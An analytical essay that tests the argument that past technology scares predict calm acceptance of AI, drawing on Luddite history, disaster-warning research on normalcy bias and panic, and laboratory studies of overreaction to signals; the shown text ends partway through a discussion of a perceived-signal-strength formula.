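# Do reactions to past technologies predict how people will react to advanced AI?

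## The argument from precedent and how to test it

The argument from precedent is that people feared the printing press, the power loom and the radio but later accepted them, so they will also accept artificial intelligence (AI), or their present fears of it are mistaken. Investors, columnists and think tanks have all published versions of this argument since 2023. Farm machinery, the telegraph, the telephone and the computer make good test cases because each has been in use long enough for historians to compare what people expected with what happened.

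### The argument at its strongest

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, invests in AI companies, argued in a June 2023 essay on the firm's website that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the Internet, had set off a moral panic. He wrote that each wave of worry about jobs comes with the claim that this time is different, and that the mass unemployment never arrives. He conceded that many new technologies have had bad outcomes, so a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. Later writers have mostly repeated his argument without this concession. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones*, from July 2026, lists nine scares, from writing to social media, and treats the historical record as nearly one-sided. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, and Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*,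 a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also find reassurance in the past.

The most careful historical argument is Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, which was online by June 2026. It opens with Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe in Venice who wrote to the Doge, the city's head of state, in the early 1470s to attack the printing press. The Doge ignored his complaints that cheap copies of Ovid were teaching young girls to sin and that printers were ruining the men who wrote books by hand.

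Most of the article concerns the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking a capital offence. Yet the active Luddites never numbered more than the low thousands, in an industry that employed as many as a million people. Most came from a skilled minority who had served seven-year apprenticeships. For the unskilled, the hardship of the 1810s was nothing new, and most of the country stood to gain cheaper cloth. The article argues that when a technology has many more winners than losers, and the winners gain enough, they will put up with the losers' protests. Transformer applies the same reasoning to AI. Software that does legal work is bad for junior lawyers, but it means lower fees for most people. Transformer predicts that the backlash will be noisy but will eventually fail, since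 hardly any guild or trade union has ever blocked a technology outright in the long run.

With the steps that writers tend to leave out filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. When important new technologies appeared in the past, many people warned that they would do serious harm.
2. People adopted those technologies all the same, because far more of them stood to gain than to lose, and opponents could seldom hold a technology back for long.
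3. The harms that the critics feared mostly failed to arrive, or passed, or weighed little against the benefits.
4. AI is like those technologies in the respects that brought about this record.

Therefore people will probably adopt AI despite their present opposition to it, and their present fears are probably mistaken.

This argument is inductive, so true premises would make its conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Its premises can be checked against the historical record, and the claim that new technologies have always caused alarm already has a counterexample. Heisel (2026), in *Americans Didn't Panic About the Telephone. We Didn't Need To*, reviewed more than 40,000 articles, including every headline about the telephone in one newspaper database from the telephone's first thirty years, and found no evidence of panic. Many of the examples in circulation come from Pessimists Archive,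 a project that collects old fears as an antidote to new ones and whose backers say they support it to defend technological progress. The clippings may well be genuine, but a collection built by looking for alarm cannot show how often a technology arrived quietly, or how often people failed to worry about something that deserved it, such as lead in petrol.

### Three claims that writers run together

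The argument from precedent combines three claims about AI, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that people will say the sort of thing about AI that they said about earlier technologies. Comparing old newspapers with new ones can settle this. The second is that people will adopt AI anyway, and figures on use bear on this. The third is that what people fear will not happen. To establish this for a past technology, a historian has to find out what happened to the people who were afraid.

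The Luddites show that a fear resembling today's can come true. The croppers, skilled cloth cutters who led the movement in Yorkshire, feared what many illustrators fear now, that a machine would do their work and make their training worthless. They were right. The machines spread, and displaced workers waited a long time for anything better. Transformer itself describes Engels' Pause, the three decades or so before the 1840s in which productivity and profits rose while wages and living standards did not. The country gained enormously in the end, but too late for most men who had been croppers in 1812. So the parallels between the croppers' complaints and the illustrators', and the fact that the machines spread anyway, don't show that the illustrators are wrong.

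Separating the claims shows that the writers disagree with one another. Komninou (2026), in *We've Been Here Before*, defends similar words and a qualified form of adoption. She argues that past concerns did not stop the technologies, but slowed them and forced developers and institutions to take human costs seriously. Transformer argues for adoption but not for mistaken fears. It accepts that disruption from AI could exceed that of the industrial revolution, and that the gap between people losing work and people finding new work might never close. Only Dossier and Andreessen also argue for mistaken fears. Dossier cites the cash machine, which people expected to replace bank tellers, although the number of tellers kept rising for decades. This is the right kind of evidence for mistaken fears because it concerns outcomes, whereas most of the other items on the list show only that people got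 used to the technology.

People getting used to a technology is weak evidence that it did no harm. A reader who replied to the Transformer article coined the name "Ad Normalis" for the mistake people make when they accept an older technology because they were born after it or met it young, and then treat their own comfort with it as proof that its critics were wrong. The critics may still have been wrong, but the technology's later acceptance shows only that people adopted it.

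"Diffusion" is a more exact term than "adoption" for the spread of a technology into actual use, as distinct from its invention or improvement. Opponents who cannot stop a technology may still slow its diffusion or change its course, and for someone in mid-career, a twenty-year delay is as good as stopping it. In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 data-centre projects in the United States, worth $130 billion, according to a Data Center Watch analysis reported by Platformer. This opposition has not led to a ban on AI, but it has had an effect, so a forecast that "the backlash will fail" has to specify what would count as failing.

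### Which past cases count

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster groups with a new case to predict its outcome. The argument from precedent depends on one, and its advocates seldom defend their choice. Andreessen's class is new technologies "that matter". Technologies mostly come to matter by spreading, so this class will show a high rate of adoption whatever the public thought, and it leaves out inventions that failed in the market or that opponents stopped. PJ Media's *Data Centers and Flock Cameras and AI, Oh My!* (2026) uses a different class. Alongside the Luddites it lists the Y2K computer bug, nuclear war and acid rain, which have little in common except that people worried about them.

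A different set of past technologies can support the opposite prediction. *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (The Atlantic, 2026) cites Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, as saying that many Americans doubt they will be among AI's winners because of the history of technology over the last 20 years. These Americans are also reasoning from precedent, but their cases are the smartphone and social media, whereas Andreessen's was electric light.

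Even a perfect record of false alarms in a well-chosen class supports less confidence than the rhetoric around it suggests. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the next outcome from a run of past ones, puts the chance that the next case goes the same way at (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of cases and s the number that went that way. If all nine of Dossier's scares were false alarms, the chance that the next is also false is 10/11, which leaves a 1 in 11 chance, about 9 per cent, that it is real. The rule assumes that the forecaster knows nothing else and that all the cases come from one unchanging process, and Dossier's hand-picked list does not meet the second condition. Still, 9 per cent is a large chance if the harm is grave.

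Critics of the argument usually attack the assumption that the process has not changed. Some point to a disanalogy, which is a difference between two cases that bears on the conclusion drawn from comparing them. Looms ran on water and steam and AI runs on electricity, but that difference has no bearing on whether workers will resist. Transformer raises a difference that does. It notes that AI threatens the work of lawyers, doctors and writers, who are more numerous than the croppers were and far better placed to influence politics, and the article's explanation of why the Luddites lost depends on their having been few and without allies. A more drastic possibility is a regime shift, a lasting change in the process that produces events, after which past frequencies stop being a guide. Krugman (2026), in *The Economics of Technological Change*, writes that two centuries of experience with machinery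 supply context for any economic scenario about AI but cannot be used to predict what will happen next.

### Two opposite errors

People can take a warning too lightly or too seriously. Normalcy bias is the tendency to disbelieve or play down a warning because things have been normal so far. A typical example is a household that stays put as a flood approaches because the river has never risen that high.

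Overreaction bias is the tendency to treat small or weak signs of change as signs of a large change. When people fear the change, the bias is also called worst-case thinking.

A record of past false alarms bears on both errors, which is why the same list can serve as evidence in one person's hands and as a sedative in another's. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the difference visible:

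odds of danger after the alarm = odds of danger before it × (chance of an alarm if the danger is real ÷ chance of an alarm if it is not)

If Andreessen is right that people panic over every technology that matters, harmful or harmless, then the fraction in brackets equals 1 and the alarm doesn't change the odds. This is a fair reason not to be frightened merely because others are, but it is no reason to feel safer. Someone who hears that people once panicked about radio, and concludes that AI is less dangerous than he had thought, has changed the odds without learning anything about AI. If he then stops looking at other evidence, the record has reinforced his normalcy bias. PJ Media comes close to this when it answers the list of old scares with "Bring it on". The list is also flawed because a warning can look false afterwards when people acted on it. Programmers spent years repairing the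 Y2K bug, and governments passed laws against the pollution that causes acid rain.

The fraction also depends on who raises the alarm. Public reactions come from people who encounter a technology as workers, customers or newspaper readers, and expert reactions come from people who build or study it. Most of the stock examples are public reactions, or complaints from clergymen and professors with no special knowledge of the technology, but experts have raised alarms before. Komninou recalls that Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, warned in 1949 that machines would do what people ask, not what they ought to ask. Arthur Samuel of IBM later replied that a machine is not a genie. With AI, the expert share of the alarm has grown. The TechCentral.ie column *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* grants that the latest and loudest warnings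 come from the people building the systems, and that this is new.

A warning from someone who understands a technology should ordinarily count for more. But Pitcher suspects AI companies of spreading scare stories to attract attention and investment, and Andreessen says much the same of researchers whose salaries depend on the risk. These suspicions are a reason to compare what experts say with what they do. Even so, a record of alarms raised by laypeople is not a record of expert warnings, and the two need to be assessed separately.

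### Five questions for every case

Arguments over precedent stay unresolved partly because each side cites a different part of the same episode, such as an alarming quotation or the eventual sales figures. Asking the same five questions about every case makes the cases comparable.

1. Who reacted, and how do we know? An opinion poll, a court record and a magazine editorial are evidence about different people.
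2. What did they fear or hope? The received answer may be wrong. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) maintains that the Luddites' concern was the consolidation of control and what the machines did to people, and that later usage turned them into enemies of technology as such. Hopes belong here too, since a list of alarms leaves them out.
3. What did they do? People may grumble and buy the thing anyway, or they may petition, strike or burn down a mill. Similar words do not guarantee similar deeds, and Wyler (2026), in *What history can teach us about AI backlash*, looks to the economic historian Joachim Voth for the conditions under which new technology leads to collective unrest.
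4. What then happened, both to the technology and to the people who had been afraid of it?
5. Which error did they make, if any? The standard has to be the evidence they had at the time. A man who ignores a sound warning and escapes unhurt has still shown normalcy bias, and one who took a reasonable precaution against a flood that never came has not overreacted.

De Strata's polemic gives a mixed result on these questions. He feared for morals and for his trade, but as far as the story goes, he only wrote about it, and the presses stayed. His prediction that cheap copies of Ovid would lead to general corruption looks like an overreaction. He was right that printing would take copying work away from scribes. His polemic is very weak evidence of what other Venetians thought of the press in the 1470s, since he was only one person and an angry competitor.

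## Normalcy bias: what studies of disaster warnings show

People who say the public has normalcy bias about AI are borrowing an idea from the study of disasters. By the late 1980s, sociologists had spent about thirty years studying how people behave in floods, fires, explosions and chemical spills, mostly in the United States. One of their most consistent findings was that people who receive a warning doubt it at first. The sociologist Thomas Drabek wrote in his 1986 inventory of the field's results that the initial response to a disaster warning is disbelief.

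The term "normalcy bias" predates the 1994 article by Haim Omer and Nahman Alon that later writers often credit for it. Quarantelli (1988) had already written of "what has been called the normalcy bias" in *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings*, so he had taken the term from someone else. Japanese researchers, including Hiroi Osamu of the University of Tokyo, adopted a translation around 1989, according to Osanai (2014) in *正常化の偏見と防災情報の有効性* ("Normalcy bias and the effectiveness of disaster information").

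Quarantelli used "normalcy bias" to mean a first reaction, the habit of reading a sign of danger as something ordinary. Omer and Alon used it to mean underestimating the probability of a disaster or the disruption it will bring. Someone who doubts a warning for two minutes, then checks it and reaches an accurate estimate, has shown the bias in Quarantelli's sense but not in Omer and Alon's. Much of the later dispute over the concept comes from this difference.

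### Why people discount warnings

The simplest explanation is that people fit a strange event into a familiar category. Quarantelli gives the examples of people mistaking a distant explosion for a truck backfiring and an earthquake for heavy traffic. Such guesses are usually right, since trucks are more common than explosions. During a flood in Denver in 1965, police drove through the suburbs with loudspeakers telling residents to leave, and a woman asked one of the crews, "What theater is it at?" Thompson (1986), in *Psychological Consequences of Disaster*, retells the story and adds that she needed several exchanges before she accepted that it was not a publicity stunt. Auf der Heide (2004), in *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, notes that people use any vagueness in a warning to reinterpret it as harmless, and that sirens, which give no details, are notoriously bad at getting people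 to protect themselves.

A history of false alarms gives people a better reason for doubt. In a nursing-home fire that Auf der Heide describes, several residents ignored the first warnings because earlier alarms had been false, and took the fire seriously only when they heard other people screaming. Thompson reports the same explanation for the heavy death toll in the 1985 Bangladesh cyclone: people had learned that the warnings were unreliable. This mechanism is the closest to the argument from precedent, since both involve reasoning from earlier alarms to the present one. The nursing-home residents had learned that their alarm was unreliable, which was no evidence about whether the building could burn.

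People also look to see what everyone else is doing. When fire broke out at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky in 1977, the comedians in its Cabaret Room carried on with their act after staff had announced the fire. Auf der Heide thinks this may have persuaded many in the audience that the warning was not serious. Almost all the deaths occurred in that room, although it also held three times as many people as its exits could handle. Other people can also prompt someone to act. Ripley (2005) interviewed Elia Zedeño for the Time magazine article *How to Get Out Alive*. Zedeño was on the 73rd floor of the World Trade Center's first tower when a plane hit it on 11 September 2001. She felt the building lurch and wanted someone to shout back that everything was fine. Instead, a colleague screamed at her to get out, and years later she still wondered what she would have done if that person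 had said nothing.

Some people do nothing because they have no plan. In the 1970s Daniel Johnson, a psychologist working on safety for the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, put people under pressure and asked them to perform basic but unfamiliar tasks. About 45 per cent shut down, often for 30 seconds or longer. When two airliners collided at Tenerife in 1977, passengers on the Pan Am plane had at least a minute to get out before fire engulfed it, yet 326 of the 396 people on board died. Ripley describes one man, Paul Heck, who had studied the safety diagram while the plane waited for take-off and who got his wife out. *Why people ‘freeze’ in an emergency* (Leach, 2004) attributes freezing to limits on how fast people can process information when events move quickly. On that account, a passenger may freeze even when he knows the plane is on fire, so a drill might help him but better evidence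 of danger would not.

Apart from Johnson's laboratory work, most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from what survivors and witnesses said afterwards. Often, several of the mechanisms could explain the same hesitation.

### How long people waited

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) investigated how people left the World Trade Center in 2001 and built causal models of why they delayed. According to Ripley's summary of the results, the nearly 900 survivors interviewed waited six minutes on average before heading downstairs, and some waited as long as half an hour. At least 70 per cent spoke with other people before trying to leave. About 1,000 people shut down their computers first.

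Disbelief was only one cause of the delay. Some people were helping colleagues, some had disabilities, and many in the second tower were following instructions to stay where they were. The interviews also left out everyone who died, and the dead may have included some of the slowest to leave.

Delay killed fewer people at the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 than the anecdotes suggest. An estimated 15,410 people got out. Most of the dead were above the point of impact and had no way down. At least 135 others died even though, in theory, they had an open stairwell and enough time to use it, but they were less than 1 per cent of those who could have left. The towers were also far from full, though nobody inside could have known that. Had the planes hit later in the day, an evacuation at the same pace would have taken more than four hours, and over 14,000 people would probably have died.

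The Denver flood gives better evidence about the warnings themselves. Drabek and a colleague, Stephenson, studied 278 families, whom they picked at random from about 3,700 that had left their homes, and compared what people did on hearing different messages. Thompson reproduces their figures:

| Gist of the message | Carried on as before | Tried to confirm it | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods or evacuations in parts of the city | 36% | 38% | 26% |
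| The river is getting higher | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| A flood is on its way down the Platte | 29% | 25% | 46% |
| An instruction to leave | 22% | 18% | 60% |

The source of the warning mattered as well. Sixty per cent of people were sceptical when the advice to leave came from the mass media or from friends and relatives, but only 22 per cent were when it came from the authorities. Some doubt was natural, because the river had not had a major flood for a century, and these families gave up their doubts more readily as the evidence improved. Even so, more than a fifth of those plainly told to leave went on with what they were doing. The true share may have been higher, because the sample included only families who eventually left.

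Estimates of how many people discount a warning also depend on whether the researcher counts checking it as a failure. After a tornado in Kalamazoo, Michigan, the researcher Hodler interviewed a random sample of 263 residents. He found that 48 per cent had sought safety, 18 per cent had disregarded the warnings, and 22 per cent had tried to confirm them by looking outside or turning on a radio or television. Thompson combines the last two groups and calls the response lethargic. This puts the share who failed to respond properly at 40 per cent, but it is 18 per cent if checking is reasonable.

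### Where the 70 and 80 per cent come from

Popular accounts often claim that about 80 per cent of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. The usual source for that figure is *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, an article on the popular science and culture site io9. The article actually gives "about 70%" and cites no study for it. It ends with a list of four publications, one of them Time, but does not indicate which claims each one supports.

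Ripley's article in Time is the most likely origin, since io9 repeats the article's story of the couple at Tenerife and its claim that people consult about four sources before acting. Ripley wrote that 10 to 15 per cent of people stay calm and act efficiently, another 15 per cent or fewer lose control, and the vast majority do very little. io9 gives 10 to 15 per cent for each of the smaller groups. Subtracting both groups from the total leaves 70 to 80 per cent, which may be how the two figures arose.

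The survivalist blogger Rawles repeats a "10-80-10" theory, credited to Leach in a popular book, in which 80 per cent of people are stunned and bewildered in a disaster. Leach's 2004 article drew on witness testimony, survivor debriefings and official inquiries into shipwrecks and air accidents. These sources are good evidence that some people freeze, but not of how many do, because witnesses tend to report the behaviour that struck them.

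In *The emergency reaction questionnaire* (2020), Zsido, Csokasi and colleagues trace the three-way split to Tyhurst's *Individual reactions to community disaster* (1951), which as far as they know was the first empirical study of such differences. Tyhurst relied on psychiatric interviews with disaster survivors. About 15 per cent had reacted in an organised way, 15 per cent had frozen in shock, and the other 70 per cent had shown varying degrees of disorganised behaviour. Building partly on Tyhurst's work, Kinston and Rosser estimated in a 1974 review that about three-quarters of a population would show "disaster syndrome", the dazed and docile state that was supposed to follow a catastrophe.

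So the famous percentage probably began as a description of how survivors behaved once disaster had struck. Tyhurst was not counting people who disbelieved a warning, and people can be disorganised while knowing that something terrible is happening. His finding is also disputed. Zsido and colleagues report that later studies found the vast majority of people behaving in an organised way, and Auf der Heide lists the disaster syndrome as a misconception. NIST's 70 per cent is the share of survivors who talked to someone before leaving, so it does not confirm the earlier figure, though some readers may think it does.

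No single percentage describes how many people do not leave after a disaster warning. In Denver, the share ranged from 40 to 74 per cent, depending on how the warning was worded.

### Is checking a warning a bias?

Disaster researchers call it "milling" when people check a warning with others and with other sources before acting on it. According to a 2001 study by Drabek, most people advised to leave before a hurricane or flood consult four or more sources. Critics of the idea of normalcy bias consider much of this checking sensible. Michael Lindell, a disaster researcher at Texas A&M University, told Ripley that most people never experience a disaster, so the most reasonable first reaction is to think that this can't be happening. Drury, Novelli and Stott, in *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies*, point to a similar argument about fire alarms,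 most of which are false or tests. Canter and colleagues interviewed 198 people about fires in homes, hospitals and other buildings, and concluded that behaviour which looked dysfunctional in retrospect usually came from attempts to cope quickly with uncertain information.

Yamori (2009) goes further in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, arguing that the bias is not strong when people face an alert and develops afterwards, as they try to make sense of what happened. After a flood, everyone knows which signs mattered, so half an hour of ordinary caution looks like denial. Researchers add to the problem by mostly studying towns where the disaster arrived. People may have acted the same way in towns where the same warning came to nothing, but nobody calls them biased.

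Hindsight is a serious problem for the concept, but probably not a fatal one. On a simple cost-benefit view, a person should leave when

chance that the danger is real × harm avoided by leaving > cost of leaving

If leaving means losing an evening and staying might mean dying, a 1 per cent chance of real danger is enough reason to leave. Someone can therefore be right that an alarm is probably false and still be wrong to stay. To diagnose normalcy bias without hindsight, a researcher would have to show either that people underestimated the danger given the information they had, or that they stayed although their own estimate should have made them leave. The figures from Denver and the World Trade Center don't show either. Osanai's observation that only 1 or 2 per cent of people evacuated after landslide warnings in Japan doesn't either, because we would need to know how often a warned household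 was really in danger.

The main rival account is the Protective Action Decision Model, which Lindell developed with Ronald Perry. It doesn't assume that people have a general tendency to disbelieve warnings. In the model, people take in official warnings, signs in their surroundings such as rising water, and social cues such as neighbours packing their cars. They use these to form a view of the threat, the actions open to them and the people advising them. They then ask whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves from it, what they could do, and whether they have to do it now. Whenever they can't answer, they look for more information. Milling is therefore a normal part of deciding, and a warning that leaves one of these questions unanswered will prolong it.

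Evidence on hurricanes fits this picture fairly well. In a 2016 statistical review, Huang, Lindell and Prater pooled 38 studies of responses to real hurricane warnings and 11 of responses to hypothetical storms. People were consistently more likely to leave if they had received an official warning, lived in a mobile home or a high-risk area, saw the storm or other people leaving, or expected severe damage to their own household. Demographic characteristics had weaker effects. Thompson describes a similar result from the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In a telephone survey of 248 heads of household within ten miles of the plant, the decision to leave was related to distance from the plant and specific directives to evacuate, while measures of coping style had little effect.

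These results favour the view that people respond to their situation. But comparing people who left with people who stayed would not reveal a bias that everyone shared equally. The Protective Action Decision Model also describes what people take into account but does not show that they weigh it correctly, so people could go through every step and still act too slowly.

### The panic that rarely comes

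If people tend to underreact, officials should worry most about getting them to move, but many have worried about panic instead. Auf der Heide defines panic as irrational, groundless or hysterical flight with complete disregard for others, and distinguishes it from fear, which is reasonable in a fire. The University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center studied more than 500 events and found that panic was of very little practical importance. P. G. Wood studied 952 building fires and gathered accounts from over 2,000 people. About 5 per cent had done something that increased their risk, but he found no evidence of irrational, antisocial behaviour.

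Panic does happen, but usually only when people believe that they are trapped in a confined space, the exits are closing, flight is the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. Newspapers report it in many other situations. After the Beverly Hills Supper Club fire, one British headline read "Panic Kills 300", but investigators found no widespread panic, and 76 per cent of the surviving patrons surveyed said staff had helped them get out.

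Drury and colleagues surveyed 448 people in Britain, including police officers, civilian safety professionals and football stewards, to find out whether people responsible for public safety believe that crowds panic. Respondents rated their agreement with general statements that crowds panic on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint. The police averaged 4.07 and the civilian professionals 3.86, so neither group leaned clearly either way. The stewards averaged 5.77, higher than the general public's 5.30. But the police and the civilian professionals accepted most of the specific claims behind the idea of mass panic, such as that emotion overwhelms reason in a crowd and that fear and rumour spread by contagion. The police also agreed both that crowds exaggerate a threat and that people underestimate it. The sample was not random, since the researchers recruited many of the professionals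 through training events and sympathetic colleagues.

The belief in panic can do harm because officials who expect panic may withhold or soften a warning, and a softened warning is easier to disbelieve. In the British survey, people who believed more strongly in mass panic were more willing to restrict information, although every group on average opposed doing so. Omer and Alon call the underlying mistake "abnormalcy bias". It is the counterpart of normalcy bias and leads people to underestimate how well victims can cope.

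### From an approaching flood to a slow change

The Denver police told residents that they had 5 to 15 minutes to leave. Warnings about a technology that changes over years rarely come with a deadline, so anyone who explains people's calm about AI by normalcy bias has to assume that the findings on floods and fires also apply to slower changes. Some plainly do not, since freezing under time pressure has no obvious equivalent over a decade. The tendency to read new events as familiar ones, the memory of false alarms and the influence of calm neighbours could all persist for years, but whether they would be as strong as in a disaster would have to be tested.

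Studies of slower natural hazards suggest that inaction by itself is weak evidence of disbelief. When Mount St. Helens, a volcano in Washington State, became active in 1980, Perry and colleagues telephoned 173 nearby residents. More than half were hearing four or more reports a day about the volcano, but only two people had left home. The researchers concluded that residents were alert and using the time to weigh their options. A survey of 302 people in earthquake zones on the American west coast found that 96 per cent expected more earthquakes, but only 7.5 per cent had bought insurance or strengthened their homes. Respondents generally believed the warning, but few thought they would suffer damage themselves.

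Thompson notes that an effective warning needs a reliable connection with the threat and a credible action for people to take. A Denver family could telephone relatives, watch the news and drive to high ground. An office worker who hears that AI may change or end his occupation can consult many sources and still not know whether it will, and he may have no comparable way to reach safety. He could reasonably keep milling for years. Researchers in Denver also knew that the flood had come, whereas the size of the danger from AI is still disputed, so anyone who says that people are underreacting to it is assuming an answer to that dispute.

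People can also err on the side of alarm. Auf der Heide reports that in chemical and radiological emergencies, where the threat is unfamiliar or invisible, people sometimes take a vague warning to mean the worst is likely, and leave on their own initiative. Daimon describes something similar in the Japanese town of Kuroshio. In 2012, the government estimated that the country's largest tsunami would strike there. Daimon argues that this extreme scenario radicalised local preparations, and he calls this the "Noah's Ark effect", in contrast to the dulling effect of crying wolf.

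Writers have nevertheless applied normalcy bias well beyond floods. Thompson, more careful than most, used past disasters to think about how people would react to nuclear war, but he listed the differences and warned that no single disaster approximates all of its features. *Normalcy bias*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing good efficiently, extends the idea to human extinction. It proposes that societies treat the small hazards they know as an upper bound on risk, as when people build on a flood plain once engineers have stopped the regular minor floods. The example is plausible, but the post cites no test of the general claim. Resilience's *Normalcy Bias* (2026) takes up the concept after the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry published its second report in November 2025. Its judgement was made after the event, so it is open to Yamori's objection.

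Nobody appears to have run a direct test. Such a test would have to record what people believed about a slow technological danger, and what evidence they had, before anyone knew the outcome. It would then have to follow the same people as the evidence changed.

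## Overreaction: experiments, worst-case thinking and technology panics

Overreaction is a stronger response than the evidence supports. It can be a belief, as when an employee hears one rumour of redundancies and concludes that he has lost his job, or an action, as when he then puts his house up for sale. It is the opposite of normalcy bias, and the same person can make both errors, depending on the kind of evidence he sees.

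People can hope for more than the evidence supports, though most discussions of overreaction concern fear. *A model of investor sentiment* (Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny, 1998) starts from the finding that share prices overreact to a series of good or bad news.

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) describes how Xerox, in the late 1980s, saw Japanese semiconductor makers moving resources into a manufacturing method based on X-rays. Xerox took this for a fundamental shift in the industry and moved significant resources of its own, but the shift never came. Schwinn, an American bicycle maker, made the opposite mistake in the late 1970s. Its managers dismissed the mountain bike as a fad, and the company lost its dominance of the American market because they were slow to respond. Yamori's objection about hindsight in the case of floods applies here too, because we know how both decisions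 turned out. Xerox's may have been reasonable given what it knew at the time.

### When strong action is not an overreaction

Households insure against fire even when they think one is unlikely, because the loss would be ruinous and the premium is affordable. The rule for leaving ahead of a flood also applies here. If spending £1,000 would prevent a loss of £100,000, the precaution pays for itself whenever the chance of that loss is above 1 per cent.

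Someone can overreact by overestimating a danger, for instance by treating it as 3 per cent likely when the evidence supports only 0.1 per cent. They can also estimate the danger correctly and spend too much on avoiding it. A 3 per cent chance of losing £100,000 is an expected loss of £3,000. Most people who buy insurance pay somewhat more than their expected loss, but £50,000 would be hard to defend. An observer who sees only the spending can't tell which mistake was made, or whether there was one. The outcome may not settle it, because the precaution may be the reason that little went wrong, as with the year 2000 bug.

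Overreacting and underreacting rarely do equal harm. Massey and Wu note that a company changing its strategy may have to close plants, build new ones or acquire new expertise, and that these costs may justify some slowness. When the harm from waiting would be irreversible, this difference favours acting early. So two people who interpret the evidence the same way can reasonably act differently.

### The regime-shift experiments

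To call a belief an overreaction, a researcher needs a correct answer to compare it with, and there seldom is one outside the laboratory. Massey and Wu designed a task that always has one. Each trial runs as follows:

1. The computer starts by drawing balls from a red bin, in which most of the balls are red.
2. Before each draw it may switch to a blue bin, in which most of the balls are blue. Once it has switched, it never goes back.
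3. The participant sees the colour of each ball but not the bin it came from.
4. After each ball, the participant states the probability that the computer has switched.

A blue ball is a sign of change, but an ambiguous one, because the red bin also contains some blue balls.

Massey and Wu set the chance of a switch before each draw at 2, 5, 10 or 20 per cent, and they also varied how much the bins differed. In the noisiest version, 60 per cent of the balls in the red bin were red, against 40 per cent in the blue bin, so a single ball was weak evidence of which bin it came from. In the clearest version, the figures were 90 and 10 per cent. Combining these gave 12 settings. Participants could see the percentages for their setting on the screen throughout, and they earned more for more accurate answers.

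Bayes' rule gives the correct answer in each setting. Suppose that change has a 2 per cent chance per period, and that an alarming signal is 60 per cent likely after a change and 40 per cent likely without one. After one alarming signal,

odds of a change = (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (0.60 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 0.031, which is a probability of about 3 per cent

Now suppose that change has a 20 per cent chance per period, and that the signal is 90 per cent likely after a change and 10 per cent likely without one. Then

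odds of a change = (0.20 ÷ 0.80) × (0.90 ÷ 0.10) = 2.25, which is a probability of about 69 per cent

Someone who answers 30 per cent in both cases overreacts in one and underreacts in the other. The answer is ten times too high where change is rare and the signal noisy, and less than half the correct figure where change is common and the signal clear. Both errors come from the same habit of reacting to the ball while ignoring how likely change was and how reliable the signal is. With a 2 per cent chance of change and the noisy signal, it takes five alarming signals in a row to bring the correct answer up to 30 per cent.

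Massey and Wu predicted that people would respond mainly to a signal and too little to the system that produced it, a habit they call "system neglect". They expected people to be most likely to overreact when signals are noisy and the setting is stable, and to underreact when signals are clear and the setting is unstable.

In Massey and Wu's first study, 40 people recruited at the University of Chicago each worked through 18 trials of ten balls. In the least stable setting with the clearest signals, a blue ball should typically have raised a participant's estimate by about 23 percentage points, but raised it by about 12. In the most stable setting with the noisiest signals, the estimate should have risen by about 6 points, but rose by about 2. People reacted too little even to the noisy signals, and did so in 11 of the 12 settings. As Massey and Wu had predicted, the shortfall was largest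 where change was frequent and the signals were clear. But their claim is about where overreaction is more likely, and this study is poor evidence that people generally overreact to noise.

Their other two studies did find outright overreaction. In one, Massey and Wu chose sequences of balls for which the right final answer was roughly 40, 50 or 60 per cent in every setting. If it had been close to 100 per cent, nearly any mistake would have been an underestimate, so careless answers alone could have looked like underreaction. The 32 undergraduates still tended to answer too high where change was rare and the signals noisy, and too low where change was common and the signals clear.

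In the last study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball, which is closer to an ordinary decision than stating a probability. A player who wants to win should start predicting blue once the blue bin is the more likely source. In the most stable and noisiest setting, participants on average first predicted blue when the chance of a switch was only 11 per cent. In the least stable and clearest setting, they waited until it was 90 per cent. Across all the settings, they changed their predictions 42 per cent more often than they should have.

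Practice helped, but mainly in the first few trials. Participants also neglected the chance of a switch, even though it was shown on their screens. Nobody can look up the equivalent number for a new technology, and Massey and Wu acknowledge that in many real situations people don't know these quantities and perhaps can't. People who argue from precedent assume that the setting is stable, meaning the chance of a switch is low, so even an impressive new machine is weak evidence of a break with the past. If they are right, much of the excitement and alarm is overreaction. But the blue balls look the same in a stable setting and an unstable one, and a forecaster who assumes the wrong setting will misjudge the evidence even if he applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

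### Weak news and strong news

People can also misjudge how informative a signal is. The main experiment in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) used two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and one with more spades. The computer chose a deck at random, and each of 500 participants saw a card and estimated which deck it had come from. Because each deck was equally likely to be chosen, the right answer was easy to calculate. If diamonds make up 55 per cent of one deck and 45 per cent of the other, a diamond justifies 55 per cent confidence that the card came from the deck with more diamonds.

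Earlier experiments of this kind had mostly found underreaction, which a survey of the field called by far the dominant bias. But none of the comparable single-card experiments in that survey had used a signal weaker than 60 per cent. Augenblick and colleagues also found underreaction to strong signals, but they found overreaction to signals below 60 per cent. People treated the very weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues estimated that people switch from overreacting to underreacting at 64 per cent.

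Their explanation is that people usually know which way a piece of news points but are unsure how far it should move them, so they settle on a middling amount. They describe the result with the formula

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

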